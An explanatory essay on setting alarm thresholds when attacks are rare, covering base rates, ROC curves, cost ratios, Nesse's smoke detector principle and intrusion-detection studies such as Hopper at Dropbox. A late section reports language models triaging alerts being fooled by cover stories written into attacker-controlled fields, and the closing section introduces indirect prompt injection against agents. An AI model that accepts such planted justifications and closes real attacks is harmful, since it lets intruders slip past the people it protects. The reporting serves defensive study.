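# Rare attacks, raised sensitivity and false alarms on rare legitimate events

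## How an alarm threshold is set when attacks are rare

A detector examines events one at a time and decides which ones should raise an alarm. Banks run detectors on payments, companies run them on network traffic, and AI developers run them on the requests people send to their models. The immune system does something similar with molecules. Most detectors give each event a score that rises with how suspicious it looks, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

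A detector errs when it flags a legitimate event (a false positive, or false alarm) or lets a malicious one through (a false negative, or miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers also call how readily a detector raises an alarm its gain, so raising the gain means lowering the threshold. The everyday word is sensitivity, but statisticians use that word for the share of attacks caught. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff mathematically. It grew out of work on radar and took its standard form in a 1966 textbook by David Green and John Swets.

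The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is hard because attacks are rare and some legitimate events look like them. The base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, may be one in 100,000 or lower. Even a tiny error rate on legitimate events then produces more false alarms than there are attacks. A legitimate event can also closely resemble an attack. For example, a system administrator who copies a whole database at three in the morning because the company is changing suppliers does more or less what a thief would do. Such events are also uncommon, so a detector trained on ordinary activity will give them high scores.

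### A million events

For example, a monitor might score 1,000,000 events, of which 999,000 are ordinary, 990 are rare but legitimate, and 10 are malicious. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for ordinary events, 3 for rare legitimate events, and 4 for malicious events. By most standards this is a good monitor, since the typical attack scores four standard deviations above the typical ordinary event. But it scores only one standard deviation above the typical rare legitimate event.

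| Threshold | Attacks caught (of 10) | Rare legitimate events flagged (of 990) | Ordinary events flagged (of 999,000) | False alarms per further catch | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 23 | 0.3 | 14 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 157 | 32 | 49 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 495 | 1,350 | 485 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 833 | 22,700 | 16,000 | 0.04% |

The counts are averages over many such batches, so a row can show a fraction such as 1.6 attacks. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 catches 3.4 more attacks and adds 166 false alarms, about 49 for each extra attack caught. Lowering it from 4 to 3 catches just as many more attacks, with about 485 false alarms for each. That leaves 1.6 attacks undetected, and lowering the threshold to 2 catches most of them, with about 16,000 false alarms for each.

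The last column gives the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks. At threshold 3, the monitor catches 84% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.18% of legitimate events, yet only about one alarm in 220 is a real attack. This is because there are 100,000 legitimate events for every attack, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. Stefan Axelsson worked out this base-rate effect for computer networks in 1999.

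The figure of 0.18% also doesn't show who is affected by the false alarms. At threshold 3 the monitor flags half of all rare legitimate events, so the administrator moving the database has a 50% chance of being flagged.

The mix of false alarms changes as the threshold falls. Rare legitimate events that resemble attacks make up nearly all of them at threshold 5, five in six at threshold 4, about a quarter at threshold 3 and under 4% at threshold 2. The first attacks can be caught with few false alarms, but catching the last ones produces far more, mostly because there is so much ordinary traffic. When a monitor raises too many false alarms, either source may be responsible, and the remedies differ.

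### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of legitimate events flagged as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. It starts in the lower left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends in the upper right, where it flags everything. A useless detector's curve follows the diagonal, and the better the detector, the further its curve bows towards the upper left.

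A common summary of this curve is the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate event. An area of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The example monitor has an area of 0.997, but this drops to 0.76 when attacks are compared with the rare legitimate events alone. All four thresholds in the example lie in the leftmost 2.4% of the plot, which contributes very little to the area.

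Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that the curve can mislead when legitimate events are abundant, because a low false-positive rate can still mean many false positives. It recommends plotting precision against the share of attacks caught instead. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that the area under the curve measures ranking and shouldn't be expected to reflect rarity or cost, and that the precision plot takes no direct account of the legitimate events the detector correctly leaves alone. They seem to be right on the narrow point about ranking. A score of 0.997 can accurately describe how well a detector ranks events, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of workload.

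Neither plot shows where to put the threshold, a limitation that the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes for the ROC curve. To set it, someone has to specify how harmful missed attacks and false alarms are.

### Where to stop

Suppose that one miss does as much harm as R false alarms, where R is the cost ratio. The total harm from a threshold, measured in false alarms, is then the number of false alarms plus R times the number of misses.

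Now lower the threshold by a hair. The monitor starts to flag the events whose scores lie in the thin slice it has just uncovered. The legitimate ones in that slice become new false alarms, at a cost of 1 each, and the malicious ones stop being misses, for a saving of R each. The step pays as long as the slice holds fewer than R legitimate events per malicious one. So the optimum threshold is the score t at which

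legitimate events at t ÷ malicious events at t = R

provided that the left side climbs steadily as the score falls, as it does here. For the monitor in the example, the formula for the bell curve turns the left side into

99,900 · e^(8 − 4t) + 99 · e^(3.5 − t)

where the first term comes from ordinary events and the second from rare legitimate ones. At t = 3 the two add up to about 2,000. That is the price of the very next catch at threshold 3, as against the average of 485 over the whole step from 4 to 3.

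Set the expression equal to 1,000 and t comes out at about 3.2. Set it equal to 100,000 and t is about 2.0. The total cost at each threshold, in units of one false alarm, shows how much hangs on R:

| Threshold | One miss = 10 false alarms | One miss = 1,000 | One miss = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 107 | 8,440 | 841,000 |
| 4 | 239 | 5,190 | 500,000 |
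| 3 | 1,860 | 3,430 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 23,600 | 23,800 | 46,300 |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, threshold 2 is more than twice as costly as switching the monitor off. At 100,000, it is the best threshold and removes 95% of the cost of having no monitor. The monitor, the traffic and the alarms are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the alarms alone whether the gain is far too high or exactly right.

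Medicine uses the same rule, expressed as a probability. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a doctor should treat when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + R), so a treatment threshold of 10% means that a missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. This form of the rule needs calibrated scores, which means that about one in ten of the events that score 10% must be true cases. Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the area under the ROC curve would be unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

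People often set thresholds without naming a cost ratio, but their choice still implies one. Many programs flag an event when its probability of being an attack passes 0.5, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the example, that would put the threshold at about 8, and the monitor would almost never raise an alarm. Another common method is to maximise the Youden index, the share of attacks caught plus the share of legitimate events left alone. Van Calster and colleagues object that this places the probability threshold at the base rate. With one attack in 100,000 events, that means treating a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 2. The person who chose it may never have considered whether a miss was that bad.

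Fixed targets have the same defect. A target of catching at least 90% of attacks would produce about 3,900 false alarms, and raising it to 99% would produce about 48,000, but a fixed target gives no reason for choosing either level.

Security teams more often start from the number of alarms they can read. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes how to set thresholds this way for a system of about 2,500 detectors, which together produced some two million scores in five hours. There were too many detectors to tune by hand, and a slightly wrong threshold meant tens of thousands of alerts an hour. The method converts each score into a p-value, the probability that normal traffic would produce an event at least as unlikely. If the system flags every event with a p-value of β or less, the expected number of alerts among n events is at most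 βn, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the model of normal traffic is accurate. A team that can read 200 alerts per million events therefore sets β at 0.0002.

In the example, a budget of 200 alarms leads to a threshold of about 4. At that point, lowering the threshold enough to catch one more attack adds about 94 false alarms. By stopping there, the team treats a missed attack as equivalent to about 94 false alarms, whether or not it would agree with that ratio. Threshold 4 may still be the team's best option. If it moved to threshold 3, it would receive 1,850 alarms, and reading 200 of them at random would show it about 0.9 attacks, compared with 5 at threshold 4.

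### The case for many false alarms

People put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a detector that missed a fire would be much worse. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that natural selection has tuned the body's defences in the same way. He wanted to explain why pain, cough, vomiting and panic so often seem out of proportion to any danger, and his answer is that these responses do little harm compared with the dangers they protect against.

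An impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be a lion for certain. In Nesse, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories, and an unprotected attack means a loss of 300,000. If flight gives complete protection, the impala does best to run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds one in a thousand. This is the best policy available even though the impala will run from almost nothing again and again, wasting energy each time.

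Nesse's claim that 999 of 1,000 flights at this threshold are false alarms holds only for noises that just reach it. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share over all flights is lower, as his own fuller calculation shows. It assumes that dangerous and harmless noises are equally common, that their distributions are two standard deviations apart, and that the cost ratio is still 1,000. The best threshold then misses four dangers in a million and responds to 99.3% of harmless noises, so half of all responses are false alarms. When only one noise in ten signals danger, 89% of responses are false alarms. The marginal and average rates also differ at the optimum in the example, where a cost ratio of 1,000 means that the last attack caught adds 1,000 false alarms, while the average is about 140 per attack caught.

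Medical practice lends the idea some support. Doctors block pain, fever and cough every day, usually without harm, as we would expect if most instances of these responses were unnecessary. But people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood.

Two Canadian computer scientists, Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, reached the same view about machines in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*. They conclude that if missing an event is very costly, the machine's owner must tolerate many false alarms, and the only answer to an unhappy user may be to show that tolerating them costs less overall. Drummond had worked on detecting wheel failures on trains, where one missed failure can derail the train. The logic is hard to dispute in that case, because inspecting a sound wheel costs far less than an accident.

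A long list of false alarms does not show that a detector's gain is too high. That would require evidence that the false alarms do more harm than the catches prevent, and precision alone doesn't measure this.

### Where the case gives out

An operator can use the same reasoning to defend any threshold. In the example, threshold 4 is right if a miss is as bad as about 94 false alarms, threshold 3 if it is as bad as 2,000, and threshold 2 if it is as bad as 100,000. An operator who defends a setting by citing the harm of a miss therefore needs an estimate of R that doesn't come from the setting itself. Nesse could find no data on how dangerous and harmless cues are distributed for any bodily defence, and he calls the harm from failing to flee difficult to estimate. He assumes that the body's thresholds are near the optimum, so the theory shows that many false alarms can be optimal, but not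 whether any given defence is set optimally.

People who carefully estimate R, the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, don't agree closely either. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries, discussing ADNEX, arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of R from 19 down to 1.5. These clinicians were considering a well-studied disease and a known operation. The harm from a missed cyberattack or weapons plot is much harder to estimate.

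Nesse points out that when the optimum is uncertain, a good system leans towards the side where costs rise less steeply. He expects this to favour more response for most defences, but when attacks are rare it can favour less. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the optimal threshold is 3.2. Setting it 1.2 too low adds about 20,600 to the total cost, while setting it 1.2 too high adds about 3,400. At a ratio of 100,000, the two errors add about equal amounts.

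The principle also requires that false alarms do little harm. Nesse's own exceptions are fever, which can cause seizures above a certain temperature, and diarrhoea, which can kill by dehydration. In such cases, the best response under uncertainty is weaker than the usual calculation would suggest. Millard and colleagues similarly argue that a low threshold makes sense for statins, which do little harm, but not for major cancer surgery.

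False alarms within a single monitor may also differ in how much harm they do. Blocking an ordinary payment is a nuisance, but blocking the rare transfer a family makes to buy a house can wreck the purchase. If, in the example, a false alarm on a rare legitimate event does ten times the damage of one on an ordinary event, and a missed attack does 1,000 times that ordinary damage, the optimal threshold rises from 3.2 to about 3.6 and the number of attacks caught falls from 7.9 to 6.4. An operator who treats all false alarms as equally harmful will make the monitor too sensitive for people whose legitimate work looks unusual.

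The best threshold also depends on how well the response to an alarm works. In the simple version of the model, the impala's flight completely prevents the harm. Nesse notes that if a response only reduces the harm, the benefit to weigh is the reduction. A security team that stops half of the attacks it flags should therefore halve its cost ratio, which moves the optimum in the example from 3.2 to about 3.4. The benefit shrinks further if people stop heeding alarms that are nearly always false. A formula with a constant R leaves out this effect, since R is constant only if every alarm gets the same attention.

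Nesse gives an example of a precaution that he suspects has gone past its optimum. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, though the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on any given day is below one in 100,000. He suggests that a town might be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. He says he hasn't done the calculation, but he rightly treats the question as one for arithmetic.

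### Imitation and rarity

Human attackers study what their targets take for harmless noise, which lions don't do with impalas, at least not from one week to the next. An attacker who knows that administrators sometimes copy databases can use an administrator's tools and work an administrator's hours, so that the attack scores lower.

In the example, suppose attackers imitate rare legitimate work so well that their average score drops from 4 to 3. Attacks and rare legitimate events now have the same distribution of scores, with 99 rare legitimate events for each attack at every score. Any threshold therefore produces at least 99 false alarms for each attack caught, and if a miss does less harm than 99 false alarms, the monitor should never raise an alarm. To keep catching 8.4 attacks out of ten, the operator must lower the threshold from 3 to 2, which raises the number of false alarms from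 about 1,840 to 23,600. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the operator shouldn't lower the threshold from 3. The best threshold is now about 3.1, which catches only 4.7 attacks out of ten and saves about a third of the cost of doing nothing, down from two thirds before.

Imitation therefore hides attacks and tempts the operator to raise the detector's sensitivity. The resulting false alarms fall first on the people being imitated.

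Rarity limits a detector even when attackers make no effort to hide. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, measured detectors by the fraction of cost that they remove compared with a trivial policy, such as never raising an alarm. They modelled the scores of the two classes as bell curves and assumed that the detector makes the best decision those scores allow (the "Bayes optimal" one). When the classes balance, their strongest detector has a 10% error rate and removes 80% of the trivial policy's cost. The saving drops to half at an imbalance of about 10 to 1 and to a quarter at about 50 to 1. Two weaker detectors become nearly indistinguishable from the trivial policy at around 20 to 1.

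Imbalance in this sense includes the costs, so with 100,000 events per attack and a cost ratio of 1,000, the effective imbalance in the example is 100 to 1. The monitor still saves 68% at that imbalance because its attacks are four spreads from ordinary events. The 10% error rate of Drummond and Holte's best detector implies a separation of only about 2.6 spreads. The best possible threshold saves less as the cost ratio falls, from 95% at 100,000 to 31% at 100 and about 1% at 10.

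The shape of the distributions matters as much as the distance between them. When Drummond and Holte replaced the bell curve with a distribution with fatter tails, meaning more events far from the average, the best possible detector saved nothing once the imbalance reached about 8 to 1. Rare legitimate events form a fat tail of this kind. The 990 of them raise the number of legitimate events scoring above 4 from about 32 in a million to 189. Drummond and Holte found that the saving survives extreme rarity only if a large fraction of each class lies in "pure regions" where the other class doesn't occur. Attackers who imitate legitimate events are trying to leave the detector no such region.

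Their conclusion that better algorithms are not the answer is fair for a fixed set of measurements, but it has little bearing on new ones. If the monitor had access to the work order behind the administrator's midnight copying, rare legitimate events might score 1 on average instead of 3. A threshold of 4 would then catch the same five attacks with 33 false alarms instead of 189, an improvement that no algorithm could achieve with the old scores alone.

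Drummond and Holte also suggest changing what counts as an event. A railway can predict whether any wheel on a car is about to fail, instead of making a prediction for each wheel. It loses little by doing so, since someone will inspect the whole car anyway. Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost had done something similar for mobile-phone fraud, classifying days of use instead of single calls.

They also exempt tasks where catching a few cases is enough. This exemption applies more widely than it seems to, because many attacks take several steps. If the ten malicious events in the example all belong to one intruder, and a single alarm exposes the whole intrusion, then threshold 5 catches the intruder 82% of the time, with 23 false alarms. Threshold 4 catches the intruder 99.9% of the time. Both percentages assume that the ten scores vary independently. An intruder who blends in at one step probably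 blends in at the next, so the true percentages would be lower.

### Three claims to keep apart

The example assumes that attacks resemble rare legitimate work. Its bell curves then imply that each additional attack caught brings more false alarms than the last. The example does not show whether worried operators set the sensitivity too high.

Whether attacks and rare legitimate events overlap depends on the detector and can be tested. The direct test uses hard negatives, which are legitimate examples that testers choose because they resemble attacks. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic can hide frequent false alarms on these lookalikes. In the example, the monitor's overall false-positive rate is 0.18% at the threshold where it flags half of them.

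To show that each additional attack caught brings more false alarms than the last, researchers have to measure catches and false alarms at several thresholds, with the same detector and on the same events. Comparing two different detectors can't show this, since one may simply have better information and catch more attacks with fewer false alarms at every setting. For the same reason, when a new detector halves the false alarms without losing catches, that isn't evidence that the old one's threshold was wrong, because it may have been the best setting for a less accurate detector.

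The claim that operators go past the optimum is the hardest to establish because it also requires a cost ratio. At a ratio of 100,000, the optimum in the example produces about 2,400 false alarms for every attack caught, which would look excessive to anyone who hadn't seen the calculation. Good evidence would be an estimate of costs made independently of the threshold, together with the number of extra false alarms needed to catch the last few attacks. Without that, an operator might raise the threshold and find that almost no extra harm gets through, but with attacks this rare it could take years to be sure.

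## Intruders in computer networks

Companies keep logs of activity on their computers, such as who logged in, which program ran, and which machine sent data where. An intrusion detection system reads these logs and alerts a security analyst when it finds signs of a break-in. Researchers began working on such systems around 1980 and soon settled on two methods.

Signature detection looks for patterns written in advance, such as a sequence of commands known from an earlier attack. Anomaly detection learns what each user or machine normally does and flags departures from it. Signatures find known attacks quickly, but they do poorly on attacks that nobody has described yet and on intruders who log in with an employee's stolen password, since a valid login breaks no rule. An anomaly detector might catch such an intruder, who will probably not behave like the employee. Operators who worry about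 unknown attacks therefore tend to prefer anomaly detection, although it also flags legitimate employees when they do something new.

An operator can raise the sensitivity of either method. Anomaly detectors usually have a threshold for how unusual an event must be to trigger an alert, and the operator can lower it. Signatures have no such threshold, but their author can make a pattern more general. The pattern will then match more variants of an attack and also more harmless activity.

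### Two intrusions in a million records

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and about as many users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each one leaves traces in ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of break-ins. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which two are malicious.

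The share of alarms that are real then follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the base rate (0.00002), d is the share of intrusions caught, and f is the share of legitimate events flagged.

| Intrusions caught | False alarms per 100,000 legitimate events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 10 | 17% |
| 100% | 100 | 2% |

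A detector that catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 events raises three alarms a day, two of them real, so its precision is 67%. If it misses 30% of intrusions, precision drops only to 58%, but if it raises ten times as many false alarms, precision drops to 17%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

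In a longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the target, but the test may have made them look better than they were. Lincoln Laboratory had run it on simulated network traffic for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, yet their false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that this was because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but left the harmless traffic much the same. If so, the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar legitimate activity. He couldn't check because US export rules prevented him from getting the data.

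In the last row of the table, the detector raises an average of 50 false alarms for each intrusion it catches. An operator might still accept this if a missed intrusion does enough harm. Axelsson rejected such a detector because he expected the site's one security officer, who has other duties, to stop paying attention once about half the alarms were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this expectation and relied on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills.

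### Unusual but harmless

Anomaly detection goes back to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who reasoned that anyone exploiting a weakness in a computer system must use it abnormally. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, object that later researchers also assumed the reverse, that abnormal use is probably an attack. They collected counterexamples. In 1990, two researchers traced the strange traffic on a computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages, very large file transfers and sudden crowds of visitors to a website.

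Gates and Taylor also deny that attacks are rare. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each probed at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. An anomaly detector that learns from such traffic may come to treat probing as normal. The frequency of probing weakens Axelsson's calculation less, because many organisations regard probing as a nuisance, as Gates and Taylor acknowledge, and an analyst looking for actual break-ins still has very few to find.

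Harmless new activity can be just as common inside a single company. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 784 million logins between machines at Dropbox, the file-storage company, over 15 months. They wanted to detect lateral movement, in which an intruder who has taken over one employee's computer logs in from there to other machines in search of something valuable. Most of the logins gave nobody any real access (print jobs, for example) or came from routine automation, and removing these left 3.5 million.

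An alarm on every login along a route not used in recent history would still have gone off more than 24,000 times, or about 1,600 times a month. These logins came from on-call staff repairing machines they rarely touch, new employees, people back from a long holiday, and people using a service unusual for their job. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its network, so as far as anyone can tell, nearly all of these alarms would have been false.

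Results from the Los Alamos National Laboratory look even worse. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran a range of detectors on 58 days of real logins there, during which a red team (testers playing attackers) was active on the network. The novelty detectors produced 32,000 signals a day, and the red team's logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins that paired a user with a machine for the first time. Canale's systems found red-team activity only once when allowed up to 100 false alarms a day.

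### Describing the attack instead

Gates and Taylor recommended that designers first decide which malicious activities they want to catch, and only then ask what might look unusual about them. Ho and colleagues took this approach when they built Hopper, which detects lateral movement. They started from the fact that the first computer an intruder takes over seldom has access to what the intruder wants. The intruder therefore has to steal someone else's credentials and use them to enter a machine that the first victim could not. A path of logins that shows both the change of credentials and the new access is suspicious even if each login looks ordinary, because employees normally log in as themselves, to machines they have permission to use.

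The logs list logins one by one and don't record who was really behind each of them, so Hopper has to reconstruct the paths:

1. For each login from machine Y to machine Z, Hopper looks for logins into Y during the previous 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allows. It links these into paths and generally treats the owner of the computer where a path starts as the person responsible for all of it.
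2. It then checks whether the credentials change along the way. Suppose that Alice's laptop logs in to Y as Alice, and Y then logs in to Z as Bob. If Bob had not logged in to Y himself that day, Alice's session must have used his credentials, and the switch is clear. If he had, either of them could have made the second login, and the switch is unclear. Hopper discards every path without a switch, even if nobody has ever taken it before.
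3. It discards about 170,000 more paths that fit known harmless situations, such as an administrator setting up a laptop for a new owner.
4. If the switch is clear, Hopper raises an alarm when the path reaches a machine that the person responsible has not used in the past 30 days.
5. If the switch is unclear, Hopper applies the same test and then scores the path by how rarely its logins have occurred. It raises an alarm only if the path ranks among the most suspicious of the past month. The analysts decide how many that is, so a budget of five alarms a day means the top 150 in 30 days.

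Rarity still plays a part in the last two steps, but only for paths that already look like the use of stolen credentials.

The researchers tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one by Dropbox's own red team. It caught 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier detector, which looks for unusual logins one at a time, raised 27,927 false alarms when set to catch as many attacks. When limited to roughly as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught 156 attacks. Hopper did better because it used information beyond the rarity of each login, much as a monitor with access to work orders could identify an administrator's midnight copying as legitimate.

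Half of Hopper's 18 misses came from errors in the company's records, such as the wrong owner for a machine. In the other half, the intruder kept to routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. Unusual legitimate work still caused many of the false alarms. Laptop set-up at a remote office, which the filter in step 3 did not cover, caused 41.5% of the false alarms on clear switches. Others came from system administrators who share a few gateway machines, which makes it hard to tell which login led to which.

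The detection rate may be too favourable, because the simulation and the detector rely on the same assumptions about how attacks work. The simulated intruders collected other people's credentials as they went, and one type stopped as soon as it reached a machine that the first victim could not use, which is the second property Hopper looks for. The red team's attack was a fairer test, since the researchers had fixed Hopper's design before they looked at it, but it was only one attack. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of that day. Dropbox also takes care to give employees access only to what they need. In a company where many people can reach almost everything, an intruder may never have to switch credentials, in which case Hopper would miss the attack.

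### Waiting for a second signal

A monitor can also wait until several weak signs point to the same person or machine. Canale tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 log events a day, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation included 26 types of attack and labelled legitimate events that resemble attacks, such as engineers responding to an emergency, the launch of a new service, nightly backups and newly installed software.

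Detectors that look for known patterns can still raise many false alarms. A set of 29 signatures, each applied to one event at a time, caught 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

The alternative keeps a running risk score, r, for each person and machine. A new signal with weight w changes it by the rule

r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

so two signals of weight 0.5 bring the risk from 0 to 0.75. The system raises an alarm at 0.7, provided that at least two signals agree or a single one weighs 0.5 or more. Without new signals, the risk halves every six hours. The weight also depends on how often a rule fires. A rule with score s that fires f times a day gets the weight s/(1 + f/10), so one that fires 90 times a day keeps only a tenth of its score. This discount made a large difference. With a much milder one, the system caught 62% of attacks and raised 290 false alarms a day,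 and with this one it caught the same share with 30.

The method does best against attackers who stay below each individual threshold. When Canale planted groups of three faint anomalies on the same person or service a few hours apart, the method detected 70% of the groups, compared with 25% for the signatures. But it can miss an attack that leaves only one kind of trace. Every system that kept to a tolerable number of alarms missed bulk reading of a database, which showed up in a single log, until Canale added a check written to detect it.

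Keeping signals in memory for longer worsened the results, because harmless unusual events also accumulate. When the time risk takes to halve was raised from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. The share of attacks the system could catch with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 56% to 33%.

### Learning from uncommon harmless work

Another way to reduce false alarms is to show the detector more harmless activity. In Canale's simulation, one set of rules produced 4,310 false alarms a day. A tuned version recorded which rules fired on which people and machines during a 12-hour trial of harmless activity, then ignored those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 69% to 60%.

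A detector can raise more false alarms when its training data lacks the less common kinds of harmless examples. Canale trained a malware classifier on the raw bytes of real Windows programs. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with software tools it had seen in training, but 29.9% of those built with a Microsoft compiler left out of the training data. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the tools used to build a program instead of what makes it malicious. A second classifier, which used features of the file's structure, still separated malware from these unfamiliar programs almost perfectly. Uncommon harmless examples therefore help most when a detector relies on superficial features, and better features can sometimes replace them.

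Exceptions also help intruders hide. If the system ignores a rule for one administrator, it ignores it for anyone using that administrator's account, and Axelsson noted that a patient attacker can train an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Tuning may also make a detector too specific to the attacks its designers had in mind. Canale wrote ten of the attack types only after finishing the rules. The tuned rules caught 85% of the older types and 22% of the new ones. The best of the systems that combine signals dropped from 97% to 30%, so unknown attacks remain a problem for both approaches.

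### Language models as a second reader

Security teams often have analysts sort alerts before anyone investigates them in depth, a step called triage. Canale gave this job to two of Google's language models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. If it judged the alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert without showing it to an analyst. A stricter version required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9.

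| | False alarms a day | Of these, from look-alikes | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 2.0 | 17 |
| Flash-lite, stricter version | 7.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 12 |

Gemini 4 removed about 96% of the ordinary false alarms and 83% of those from look-alikes. Look-alikes made up half of all false alarms before triage and about four fifths afterwards. The numbers are small, since the test covered a day and a half and left only five false alarms, but they are consistent with look-alikes being the hardest harmless events to recognise.

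Closing alerts also has the same effect as raising the threshold. Gemini 4 removed 44 false alarms but lost 12 attacks, and hardly any security team would accept fewer than four false alarms removed for each attack lost. However, the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, which Canale concedes is far more than a real company would. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and the model made errors at the same rates, it would remove about 3,700 false alarms for each attack it lost, which an overworked team might accept.

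Attackers can exploit the model's tendency to accept legitimate exceptions by passing an attack off as a rare legitimate event. Canale had another language model write text into fields that an intruder controls, such as a file name or the stated reason for a request, and let it try again after seeing the verdict. Direct orders to the triage model rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as the claim that a debugging tool was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SREs are the engineers who keep a service running). Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without a cover story, and it closed 56% of the rest within eight attempts when cover stories were added. For Gemini 4, the latter figure was 17%.

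Canale's recommended design sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts and lets Gemini 4 close only the others, under the stricter rule. In three simulated runs, the model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three further runs, it missed four. Most of the protection came from limiting which alerts the model could close, since four fifths of the detected attacks in the first three runs reached an analyst regardless of the model's answer.

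### Whether operators set the gain too high

This evidence shows a hard trade-off, but it doesn't show an operator setting a detector's sensitivity above the optimum. Axelsson's site was imaginary, Dropbox never used the detector that would have raised 24,000 alarms, and Canale's company was simulated. Gates and Taylor come closest to describing such a mistake when they complain that researchers cared more about catching attacks than about false alarms. One group they quote reported a false-alarm rate of "only 4.6%", which would mean about 4,600 false alarms a day at Axelsson's site. But Gates and Taylor also say that very few anomaly detectors came into wide use, which may mean that operators saw the problem and avoided them.

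Hopper's results allow a rough estimate of how many more false alarms it takes to catch the last few attacks with the same detector and the same events. When the budget for unclear switches rises from five alarms a day to 11, Hopper catches all 180 attacks of that kind instead of 171. The false-alarm rates that Ho and colleagues report imply about 900 more false alarms over the 13 months of the test, or roughly 100 for each additional attack caught. The ratio is this low because the researchers had inserted nearly all of those attacks themselves. If a company suffers one such attack a year, the higher budget adds about 820 false alarms a year and raises the chance of catching the attack by five percentage points, which works out to about 16,000 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

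At ten minutes per alarm, that is about 2,700 hours of an analyst's time. A company that stores files for hundreds of millions of people might reasonably spend this time to stop one serious breach, unless the extra alarms made its analysts careless with the others. If the time is worth spending, the lower budget is too low and Hopper's gain is below its optimum. Ho and colleagues based the budget on how many alerts analysts have time to read, and didn't estimate what a breach would cost.

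## Hijacked AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. For example, if a user asks for a summary of this week's messages about a project, the model calls a tool that searches the inbox, receives the result as text, and uses it to select the next call until the task is finished.

The model receives the user's request and the tools' results as text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. Anyone who can write text the agent will read, for example in a web page, email or file, can therefore plant an instruction that the agent may follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent uses access that its owner gave it, so each of its actions may look ordinary.

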